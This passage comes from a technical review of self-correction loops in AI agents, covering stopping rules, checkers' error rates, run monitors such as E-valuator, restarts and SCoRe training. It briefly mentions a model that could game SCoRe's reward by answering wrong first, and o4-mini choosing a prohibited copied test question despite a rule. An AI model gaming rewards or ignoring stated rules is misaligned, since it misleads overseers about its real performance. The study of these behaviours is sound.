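The effect of repeated failures also grows differently from an integrator's output. In Gumaan's tests, a second record of the same failure raised the log-probability of repeating it by a further 3.3 nats, but a third added only 0.7, whereas an integrator would have added the same amount each time. The failure's age mattered little, since moving the failed call earlier in the transcript lowered the effect by just 0.9 nats.

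The effect can also occur when no actuator is blocked. In the tool-calling experiment, the correct call would have worked immediately, and in the running-total task nothing blocked the model. In both cases, the model imitated its history, which can happen even if every action takes effect. Sarhadi's broader description of windup is closer to what agents do, because it requires only an internal state that no longer fits the situation, but it still begins with an actuator at its limit.

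An experiment could test for true windup by having a tool return errors for a set number of rounds, whatever the agent did, and then start working. Researchers would then count the rounds until the agent behaved like one that had reached the same state of the task without those failures. A third group should have an equally long history without failures, to separate the effect of the errors from that of a long prompt.

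The agent would also need to know that the tool was working again. Without that information, avoiding a tool that has failed ten times is sensible. Distortion that continued after the agent was clearly told this would be better evidence of windup.

Varying the length of the blockage would also test for windup. In the simulation, after a blockage of five rounds, the output stays at 2 for two rounds after release and falls to 1.25 in the fourth. After a blockage of ten rounds, it stays at 2 for seven rounds and falls to 1.25 in the ninth. If agents wind up like this, longer blockages should cause longer recoveries. If most of the harm comes from one recorded failure, as in Gumaan's tests, recovery time should soon stop increasing as blockages get longer. None of the experiments described here removed an obstacle as the simulation did, so they support the claim that an agent's history affects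 its later attempts, but not that agents wind up.

### Fresh starts, summaries and resampling

A program with a fixed budget must either continue with the old transcript, shorten it or discard it. Adnan and Kuhn allowed six attempts per problem and compared continuous debugging with restarting from the original task. They restarted when the fitted curve had fallen by either 50% or 80%.

| Model | Continuous debugging | Restart after a 50% fall | Restart after an 80% fall |
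|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Average of nine models | 81.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% |

Restarts helped most models and also cut DeepSeek-Coder-V2's token use from about 108,000 to about 89,000. Llama and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which gained the most in the middle column, restarted after a single debugging attempt. Their gains may therefore come from an early second try at the problem, and the exact timing may matter little. The study did not include a comparison with six independent attempts, which would have tested this.

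On harder tasks, a fresh context may not help. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), coding agents made 20 attempts with each kind of context under a shared budget of 60 calls. Fresh context changed how the agents failed but did not raise their success rate. The 40 runs left 38 failed patches for further study, so the tasks were probably too hard for either method to show an advantage. The researchers also combined pairs of failed patches, in case each contained part of the solution. Of 162 pairs, 51 produced a clean new combination, but none of these passed the tests.

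A restart can lose useful information as well as harmful examples. In the Blocksworld experiment by Stechly and colleagues, repair worked clearly better than fresh attempts when the feedback named the first error. In Li and colleagues' programming results, earlier replies often contained code that later turns needed. Clearing the prompt also does not repair damaged files unless the program restores earlier versions of them.

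Summaries are meant to keep what is useful from failed attempts. The notes in *Reflexion* did this in AlfWorld, where agents that used them solved tasks that plain retrying did not. Cheng and colleagues tested a stricter method, in which the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the failed draft, then used that strategy to select the draft's correct and useful steps. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 16.9% with the wrong draft, 43.7% with the filtered draft, and 47.0% with no draft. On one set of mathematics problems, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0% with the filtered draft and 80.4% with no draft. Filtering at least doubled the computation, so a fair comparison would give fresh attempts the same amount.

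Sinha and colleagues tried a simpler way to shorten the record, which was to keep only the most recent turns. Gemma 3 12B maintained its running total for longer this way, and smaller windows worked better. The method suits that task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, but an agent repairing software may need a requirement or test result from much earlier.

Training can teach a model to ignore bad drafts, but it may then ignore good ones too. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error in a draft and to reuse drafts it judged correct. On difficult problems from the 2024 AIME competition, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft. Its accuracy with a correct draft fell noticeably after training.

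## Estimating hidden correctness and deciding when to stop

After each round, the program running a self-correction loop must either keep the current answer or ask for another revision. The best choice depends on whether the answer is right, which the program usually has to judge from indirect evidence, such as a score or a model's verdict. Control theory has a test for whether such evidence is enough to work out a system's hidden state.

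### What repeated scores leave undetermined

A system is observable if its measured outputs over time are enough to determine its internal state. The Rutgers textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* derives the test for linear systems. Suppose the state x is a vector of n numbers that changes according to xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ, and each measurement is yₜ = C·xₜ. The first measurement is C·x₀, the second C·A·x₀ and the third C·A²·x₀. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent.

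Now let the state be the true quality q of a draft and the constant bias b of its checker. The checker's score is q + b, so C is (1, 1). While nobody edits the draft, neither number changes, so A is the identity and CA is also (1, 1).

| Measurement | Weight on quality | Weight on bias |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 1 | 1 |
| Second score | 1 | 1 |

The second row repeats the first, so the matrix has rank 1, which is too low to determine two unknowns. A score of 8 could mean a quality of 8 with no bias or a quality of 5 with a bias of 3, and more scores of 8 would not distinguish between the two. An independent measurement of quality, such as an expert's grade, adds the row (1, 0) and raises the rank to 2, so a grade of 5 would mean the bias is 3.

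A second checker with its own unknown bias does not have the same effect. It adds a row but also a third unknown, so the rank is 2 when it needs to be 3. Comparing the two scores gives the difference between the biases but not the size of either.

Revising the draft changes its quality while the bias stays constant, but this doesn't let an observer separate the two, because nobody knows in advance how much a revision will change the quality. Lecture notes from syscop, a control laboratory in Freiburg, include a system in which two hidden quantities both affect one output. An observer can separate them if they change at different, known rates. If quality were known to halve every round, for example, the rows would be (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the rank would be 2. In the earlier loop with a biased sensor, the corrections also depend on the biased reading, which makes the second row a multiple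 of the first for any gain.

Engineers have long treated an unknown bias as an extra part of the state. *Observability conditions for biased linear time invariant systems* (Bembenek, Chmielewski and Kalata, 1998) studies when additional measurements make such biases observable.

### Adding the checker's errors to the model

Many agent loops get a verdict of "accept" or "reject" instead of a score. The linear test does not apply directly to these loops, but a similar ambiguity remains. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop with four rates. The correction rate c and the damage rate d describe the reviser, as before, and the false acceptance rate f and the false rejection rate r describe the checker.

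If a share a of the answers are right, the checker accepts 1 − r of those and f of the rest. The overall acceptance rate is therefore

(1 − r)·a + f·(1 − a) = f + (1 − f − r)·a = f + J·a

where J is the checker's discrimination. Wu and colleagues call a the true validity, and it is the same quantity as accuracy in the two-rate model. An acceptance rate of 60% could mean 50% accuracy with f at 30% and r at 10%, or 80% accuracy with f at 20% and r at 30%.

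*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports enough counts to calculate these rates for a recent system. On retail tasks, a final checker accepted 54 of 137 failed runs and rejected 16 of 92 correct ones, so f was 39%, r was 17% and J was 0.43. On a small set of airline tasks, it accepted 16 of 41 failed runs and rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, so J was only 0.20. A developer who had measured the checker only on retail tasks would have overestimated how well it judged airline tasks.

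If f and r stay constant and J is positive, acceptance and accuracy rise and fall together. They can move in opposite directions when the checker's errors drift, as in this hypothetical loop:

| Round | Accuracy | f | r | J | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 10% | 0.55 | 71% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 74% |

Such drift can occur when revisions make wrong answers more convincing. Wu and colleagues also blame a low J for the mismatch, but a low J that is positive and constant cannot make the acceptance rate and accuracy move in opposite directions. It only makes changes in accuracy hard to detect. With J at 0.1, a 10-point fall in accuracy lowers the acceptance rate by 1 point.

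### From votes to a decision

The researchers' stopping method, VRR-Stop, estimates the probability that the current answer is right and compares it with a threshold. It asks the checker for several verdicts on the same answer. Suppose that s verdicts accept the answer and m reject it, and that the program's belief before the vote was p. The evidence for the two possibilities is

Right: R = p·(1 − r)ˢ·rᵐ

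Wrong: W = (1 − p)·fˢ·(1 − f)ᵐ

and the new belief is b = R/(R + W).

The reviser from the earlier example has c = 0.20 and d = 0.05. The starting belief that its answer is correct is 60%, and the checker has f = 0.20 and r = 0.10. If the checker accepts the answer in two of three verdicts, R is 0.6 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0486 and W is 0.4 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.0128. The belief rises to R/(R + W) = 0.0486/0.0614, or 79%.

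The expected gain from another round is the chance of a fix minus the chance of a break:

(1 − b)·c − b·d

This is positive only while b is below c/(c + d), the fixed point of the two-rate model. Here the threshold is 80%.

| Accepting verdicts | Belief that the answer is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.3% | Repair |
| 1 of 3 | 9.5% | Repair |
| 2 of 3 | 79% | Repair |
| 3 of 3 | 99% | Stop |

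With two accepting verdicts, the expected gain from revising is only 0.2 percentage points, so even a small penalty for computation would make stopping the better choice. A more destructive reviser would have the same effect. With c at 0.32 and d at 0.79, the threshold is 29%, and VRR-Stop would keep the answer after the same votes. A majority vote would stop in both cases because it does not depend on the reviser's error rates.

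A repair changes the belief that the answer is correct in the same way it changes accuracy in the two-rate model, and the next vote starts from this updated belief. If only one of three verdicts accepted the first answer, the belief after repair is 27%. Three verdicts accepting the repaired answer would then raise it to 97%.

The method looks only one round ahead and treats every answer as either right or wrong. It would therefore undervalue a revision that brings a text much closer to its target length without reaching it.

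### Estimating the four rates

Wu and colleagues estimated c and d from up to 300 pairs of answers, taken before and after a repair and labeled right or wrong. They also used labels to estimate the starting accuracy. They estimated f and r without labels, by collecting repeated verdicts from the checker on many answers. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the vote counts form two overlapping groups. They used a statistical procedure to estimate each group's acceptance rate and assumed that the group with the higher rate contained the right answers.

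This is consistent with the rank example because the procedure adds assumptions that the example lacked. It treats repeated verdicts as independent and assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In a test on 300 problems, it estimated that the checker accepted 91% of right answers, close to the true 88%. But it estimated that the checker accepted 23% of wrong answers, when the true rate was 49%. This is probably because the checker consistently accepts some wrong answers, which then have the same vote counts as right ones, so the procedure classifies them as right.

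The procedure also fails for a checker that always returns the same verdict on the same answer, such as a program that runs the code. Repeated verdicts then add no information, so a developer has to estimate f and r from labelled answers.

### A fallback for weak checkers

If J is close to zero, the two groups of vote counts coincide and the estimates become meaningless. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, which does not use the four rates. It keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new one beats it by a set margin. They set this margin at five votes, out of a possible eight for each answer. An answer with four or more votes is therefore never replaced, because a new one would need at least nine.

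If verdicts are independent, the probability that a wrong answer replaces a right one in a given round is at most

exp(−(M·J + δ)²/(2M))

where M is the number of verdicts and δ is the margin. For the weakest checker in the study, with a J of 0.03, this bound is about 18%, but the exact probability is only 0.6%. The protection is weaker if the verdicts tend to share the same mistake, because a convincing wrong answer can then win all eight votes at once.

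### Tests under favorable and hostile conditions

The main experiments used small models from 2024, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In most experiments, the same model wrote, judged and repaired the answers. The researchers made repair harmful through what they call prompt mismatch: they changed numbers or conditions in the reviser's copy of each problem, while the checker and the final grading used the original.

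In one test, repair first helped and then did harm. The researchers limited first answers to 256 tokens, which cut many solutions short. Two rounds of repair raised accuracy from 45% to 87%, largely by completing those solutions. The prompt mismatch began in the third round, and by the sixth accuracy had fallen to 12%. Fresh, independent attempts stayed between 47% and 85%. VRR-Stop finished at 69% because the rates measured in the first round did not indicate that repair would start to do harm. Since the researchers caused the decline, the test shows that repair can become harmful after helping, but not that this is typical.

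The main stress test had the mismatch from the start. Qwen2.5-3B answered 500 GSM8K problems, and the checker gave eight verdicts per round.

| Rule | Final accuracy | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| One forced repair | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five forced repairs | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop when most verdicts accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least 85% of verdicts accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
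| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| VRR-Stop with the true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 points, but forced repair revises every answer regardless of the checker's verdicts, even when all eight accept it. The gap therefore mostly measures the harm done by a reviser working on the wrong problem. VRR-Stop was not clearly better than making no repairs, with a gain of 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8). It beat the majority vote by 3.2 points, a statistically significant difference.

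VRR-Stop also did better with its estimated rates than with the true ones, probably by luck. It underestimated the false acceptance rate by 19 points, so it gave acceptances too much weight and repaired less often. This helped because most repairs in that setting did harm.

One problem from this test involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The model correctly answered 75 dollars, but only four of the eight verdicts accepted the answer. The reviser's copy of the problem said every 17 minutes, so the reviser changed the answer to 40 dollars, which six verdicts accepted. With the true rates and a starting belief of 70% that the original answer was correct, four accepting verdicts lower the belief to 27%, just below the 29% threshold, so VRR-Stop would also have triggered this repair. One more accepting verdict would have raised the belief to 75% and prevented the repair.

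The results varied across other settings:

| Setting | J | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct prompts | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mismatched prompts | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mismatched prompts | 0.23 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, mismatched prompts | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
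| Llama-3-8B, mismatched prompts | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single tool calls | 0.07 | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

With correct prompts, the damage rate was only 2%, and the crudest rule, five forced repairs, did best. VRR-Stop kept most of that gain. In most other settings, it helped mainly by avoiding most of the damage. For Qwen2.5-7B with mismatched prompts, it did this by never repairing. It did not do this for Llama-3-8B, where accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

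VRR-Guard did slightly better than VRR-Stop in the main stress test, although the researchers present VRR-Guard as the fallback. It needs more computation because it looks at all five repairs before choosing. The researchers chose its five-vote margin by trying every margin from zero to eight on the same settings, so its results may be somewhat optimistic. They decided in advance which method suited each setting and did not test a program that switches between the two while running.

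Wu and colleagues also conclude that a stronger checker does not remove the risk of repair. On GSM8K, where the checker had a J of 0.805, five forced repairs still cut accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. But forced repair ignores the checker, so it cannot benefit from a better one. VRR-Stop with the true rates provides better evidence because it used that checker and still finished at 66.3%, below the accuracy with no repair.

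### Why the belief failed for Llama

Llama-3-8B accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. The estimation procedure put its false rejection rate at 8%, when the true rate was 61%. More data made the estimate worse, as it had been 27% with 120 samples.

The estimation error changes the program's decision about a typical right answer, which received about three of the eight votes. The program starts with an 80% belief that the answer is right. With the true rates, three votes leave that belief almost unchanged, and the program keeps the answer. With the estimated rate, a right answer should almost never get five rejections, so the belief drops to about 0.2%. This is far below the 5% threshold, so the program calls for a repair that breaks 94% of right answers. The paper attributes the failure to a belief that was too high,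 but its own formula implies that the belief was too low.

VRR-Guard preserved 79.3% accuracy in this setting. Removing its margin and simply choosing the answer with the most votes lowered accuracy by 45 points.

An inaccurate estimate matters only if it changes the decision. For Mistral-7B, the estimated false acceptance rate was 66 points too low, but VRR-Stop finished within 0.3 points of the version with the true rates. In simulations, the estimated gain had the wrong sign 18.3% of the time when J was at most 0.15 and the true gain was within 10 points of zero, compared with 1.4% when J was above 0.4 or the true gain was more than 30 points from zero. In a simplified version of the loop, the calibration data needed grows with 1/(J²·Δ²), where Δ is the gain's distance from zero, so halving J quadruples the data needed.

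### How late current coding agents stop

Current coding agents damage their correct work much less often than the revisers in those stress tests, but they keep working long after solving a task. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every step of an agent's run and later checked each distinct version with tests the agents never saw. The Seed-OSS column below uses SWE-bench Pro, and the other columns use SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 tasks from Python projects. The percentages cover runs that reached a correct patch at some point.

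| Outcome | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3-Coder | Laguna-XS.2 | Seed-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edit was already correct | 80% | 82% | 70% | 38% |
| Correct patch survived to the end | 88% | 96% | 84% | 79% |
| Agent broke it, then fixed it | 8% | 3% | 11% | 17% |
| Agent broke it and finished wrong | 4% | 1% | 5% | 4% |

In successful runs, GPT-6 Luna typically took another 6 steps, or 36% of the run, after its first correct patch. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached a correct patch at step 9 and then took another 10 steps. Agents spent about half to two-thirds of these extra steps running tests and other checks.

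Much of this work is reasonable, because the agent has no confirmation that its patch is correct. If GPT-6 Luna always stopped after its first edit, it would lose the 20% of these runs that needed a later edit and save at most the 4% that it eventually spoiled. Better stopping could therefore save at most the wasted steps, and saving all of them would require a perfect signal of correctness.

### Sequential tests of agent runs

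Other methods monitor a run and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of stopping a good run, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of stopping it. A sequential test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test on top of any checker that scores each step. After every step, the test calculates how many times more probable the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. In successful runs, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1, so if the ratio were exact, a threshold of 20 would raise a false alarm in at most 5% of them.

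The researchers estimate the ratio from half of their labelled runs. They then record the highest ratio each successful run in the other half reached, and use these values to set a threshold that few future successful runs should exceed. The labels show only whether each run ended in success, so nobody has to grade individual steps.

A few hundred labelled runs were enough in their experiments. The minimum number of successful runs for setting the threshold is

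n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

where α is the permitted rate of false alarms and δ is the permitted chance that the calibration data mislead. To keep the total below 5%, the researchers split it into 4.5% for α and 0.5% for δ, which requires at least 116 successful runs. For a total of 10%, the minimum is 49. Since half of the data go to learning the ratio, the full set needs about twice as many.

This step is needed even when the score is well calibrated. In the paper's example, a checker accurately assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the other 1%. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 in the first group and 500 in the second succeed. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success would therefore discard about half of the successful runs.

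On HotPotQA, the researchers compared several rules with a generous limit of 40% false alarms:

| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score is below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on the score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught most failures while staying within the limit, but the practical savings were more modest. On MATH, it used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved as many tokens and left accuracy at about 48%, assuming those problems used an average number of tokens. E-valuator did better on another dataset, keeping up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

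*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule, which raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a fixed threshold set using labelled runs. On MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, this rule caught about as many wrong solutions as one version of E-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the steps. This appears to conflict with Sadhuka and colleagues' finding that E-valuator stopped failed runs sooner. Part of the explanation may be that Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only for the failures each rule caught, which favors rules that miss the harder ones.

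The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these rules. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors that used a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions. Monitors that used Mistral's own token probabilities, which are available without extra computation, caught about half.

### What labelled data each rule needs

Some stopping rules need no labelled data. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a statistical version of majority voting over independent answers. The program stops sampling once it has enough evidence that one answer is the model's most common, and the method limits the chance of ever choosing an answer that isn't. It needs no labels because the guarantee concerns how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. The program therefore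 accepts a wrong answer if a misunderstanding makes it the most common.

Another option is to ask a model when to stop. In *TUMIX* (2025), several agents with different tools revise their answers after reading one another's. Later rounds often discarded correct answers. Asking a model whether to stop, after at least two rounds, worked better than stopping when the majority answer stayed the same for two rounds or when the model's confidence was high.

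| Rule | Condition for stopping | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A set number of rounds has passed | None to run, but some to choose a good number |
| Majority of verdicts | More than half accept | None |
| Confidence threshold | Enough verdicts accept, or a score crosses a set level | None for an arbitrary level, but labelled runs for a guarantee |
| Most common answer | One answer is shown to be the most frequent | None |
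| VRR-Stop | The belief reaches c/(c + d) | Starting accuracy and up to 300 answer pairs from before and after repair |
| VRR-Guard | The budget runs out, and the program returns the best answer | A small sample to test whether J is near zero |
| E-valuator | The evidence of failure crosses a threshold | A few hundred complete runs, including enough successes |

The labelled examples must resemble the runs on which the rule will be used. Wu and colleagues warn against reusing their rates with a new model family, checker or repair prompt. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) similarly notes that calibrated thresholds lose their guarantee when the length of the reasoning or the behavior of the signal changes. The paper's test needs no labelled calibration data because it accumulates evidence from how far a signal departs from its recent average.

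VRR-Stop estimates whether one more repair would help, while E-valuator estimates whether the whole run will fail. A run that is likely to fail may still be worth continuing if the next repair has a good chance of fixing it.

### Stopping a run to start again

Stopping a failing run can save money even if no new run replaces it. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on completed coding runs labelled by their final test results. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% while keeping 99% of successful runs. On a more expensive subset of SWE-bench Pro, it saved up to 31%, or 48% with a different underlying model. General-purpose judges that read the same parts of each run cost 10 to 100 times as much per check.

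*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) gets more detailed labels by replaying an agent's commands and testing its intermediate patches. A monitor trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B also worked on three other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, without further training. When the researchers limited false alarms to 5%, the monitor stopped too few runs for restarts to help much, so they tested restarts with limits of 10% and 25%. Higher limits free more budget for new attempts but discard more runs that would have succeeded.

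*Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that restarting is justified only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed within the remaining budget than the current one. If the current run has a 30% chance of success and a new attempt has 25%, restarting is a mistake, even though the current run will probably fail. A monitor that predicts failure may also have learned only which tasks are hard. It would then predict well across a mixed set of tasks but could not tell good attempts from bad ones on the same task, and a new attempt would face the same difficulty with less budget.

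## Training models and designing loops for reliable correction

Verify-first prompts, stopping rules and context resets work around a model's tendencies without changing them. Developers can also train a model to revise better, or build a loop with more informative checks and a way to undo bad revisions.

### Teaching a model to change its answer

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that models learn self-correction poorly through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. The paper's alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

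The table below compares versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. The study reports fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, so fixes were recalculated as a share of initially wrong answers and breaks as a share of initially right answers.

| Training | First answer | After one round | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
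| Same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Same, plus right answers that stayed right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

In the fifth row, no answer switched between right and wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this behavior collapse. A model that gives its best answer first and then repeats it can get as much reward on the training problems as one that corrects itself. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts collapsed in the same way.

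Training on fixed examples also taught models to correct mistakes unlike their own. In a programming test, a model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by an older model, PaLM 2, almost matching SCoRe's 60.6%. But when each model revised its own programs, the accuracy of the model trained on paired answers fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards right second answers, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus of α·(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α set to 2 for illustration, the rewards are:

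| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A model gets less total reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for never finding the right answer. It could also get more reward by deliberately starting with a wrong answer. First answers were 60.0% accurate with or without the bonus, so there is no sign that this happened. The bonus increased the gain from revision from 2.6 to 4.4 points.

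Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction lowered a model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. But on the HumanEval programming problems, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

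The benefit over ordinary training was smaller. A version trained to give only one answer reached 61.8% on MATH, so learning to revise added 2.6 points to the final result. But revision used a fixed computing budget better than independent sampling did. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over 32 independent answers gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once before the vote gained 10.5.

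These models date from 2024, and the researchers trained them for only one round of correction. The rates in the table imply a fixed point of 86%, but Kumar and colleagues warn that later rounds may be less effective than the first.

### Recovering from planted errors

Many newer models write a long reasoning trace before answering, and they can check and revise their work inside it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting errors. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model altered a number, operation or phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text. In one case, the altered text put overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with that figure, then noticed that the rate given in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the error.

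The researchers also had every model continue altered solutions that a different model had begun. The results for GSM8K were:

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own solution | Error in another model's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
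| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most of the errors. QwQ, the other reasoning model, did much worse when continuing someone else's text, apparently because its checking depended on its own writing style. Llama recovered fairly often even without special training for long reasoning, which suggests that such training strengthens an existing ability.

Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. A changed number often contradicts the problem statement, which is still in the prompt, but a model that misread the statement may misread it again when it checks its work.

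Sometimes prompting a model to check its work is enough for it to correct an error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) added the word "Wait" immediately after an error planted in a model's reasoning. For many types of error, this raised the recovery rate by less than 10 percentage points.

### Whether later reflection changes the answer

Models rarely change an answer once they have reached it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight reasoning models and located every possible answer stated in them. More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next only confirmed the earlier answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Everything after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

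The 2% figure understates the models' ability to correct themselves. It includes passages that follow right answers, where there is nothing to fix. It also leaves out errors that a model corrects before stating its first answer. DeepSeek-R1 could correct many of the planted errors this way.

*AhaPro* avoids the first problem by calculating separate rates for answers that began wrong and answers that began right. On its picture puzzles, newer models still left most of their initial errors uncorrected. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 11.9% of its wrong first answers and GPT-5.5 corrected 5.9%, and neither changed a right answer to a wrong one. But only 4.5% of Sol's first answers were right, so it had at most 18 right answers to change. Gemini 3.5 Flash started with 42.2% of its answers right, corrected 4.0% of its wrong answers, changed 4.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and finished with 42.8%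 right.

A change of approach in the middle of a reasoning trace is not necessarily a good sign. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such changes were rare and generally went with lower accuracy, at every stage of training. Accuracy may be lower partly because models change approach when they are already doing badly on a problem.

Similarly, models often repeat a kind of failure even after explicitly reflecting on it. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), every model improved on an open-ended task after reflecting, but 85% of 567 attempts repeated the original kind of failure. For instance, o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying existing test questions while choosing a prohibited one. Reasoning models improved less than the others, but results varied too much to conclude much from that difference.

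Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from traces that contain reflection. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two small models on each set, using the same number of tokens. Training on traces with six answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better revision for only 0.3. The longer traces may have helped by showing several routes to the same solution.

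Training can still improve revision. The training traces mostly repeated right answers, so they contained few corrections to imitate. SCoRe rewarded corrections directly and got a larger gain from them.

### CyberCorrect's typed errors and rollback

CyberCorrect, the system in which Wu and colleagues treat the model as the plant, tries to replace "please reconsider" with a specific diagnosis. Its detector estimates the type, location and severity of an error. It asks the model for five fresh solutions, for its confidence in each step, and for a check that each step follows from the last. The severity score s runs from 0 to 1:

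s = 0.4·(disagreement among the fresh solutions) + 0.35·(1 − lowest confidence) + 0.25·(1 if any step fails, otherwise 0)

One problem asks for the total discount when a store takes 20% off and then another 15% off the reduced price. GPT-4 added the two percentages and answered 35%. Only three of its five fresh solutions agreed, its confidence in the faulty step was 35%, and that step failed the logic check. The score was 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.25, or 0.64, well above the 0.3 threshold for an error.

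The repair prompt depends on the type of error. A calculation error leads to a prompt to recompute the step, a gap in the logic to a prompt for the missing reasoning, and a doubtful premise to a prompt to re-examine the facts. In the example, GPT-4 corrected its answer to 32% after a prompt with the explanation that the second discount applies to the reduced price. Scores above 0.7 trigger a rewrite from the faulty step onward, while lower scores trigger small edits.

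The disagreement term can miss a conflict with the answer under review because it compares the fresh solutions only with one another. If all five had been 32% while the current answer was 35%, the term would have been zero.

The loop runs for at most three rounds and stops early if the score changes by less than 0.05. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the program restores the previous version. If an answer changes and then changes back in the next round, the program treats this as oscillation and chooses the version with the lowest score.

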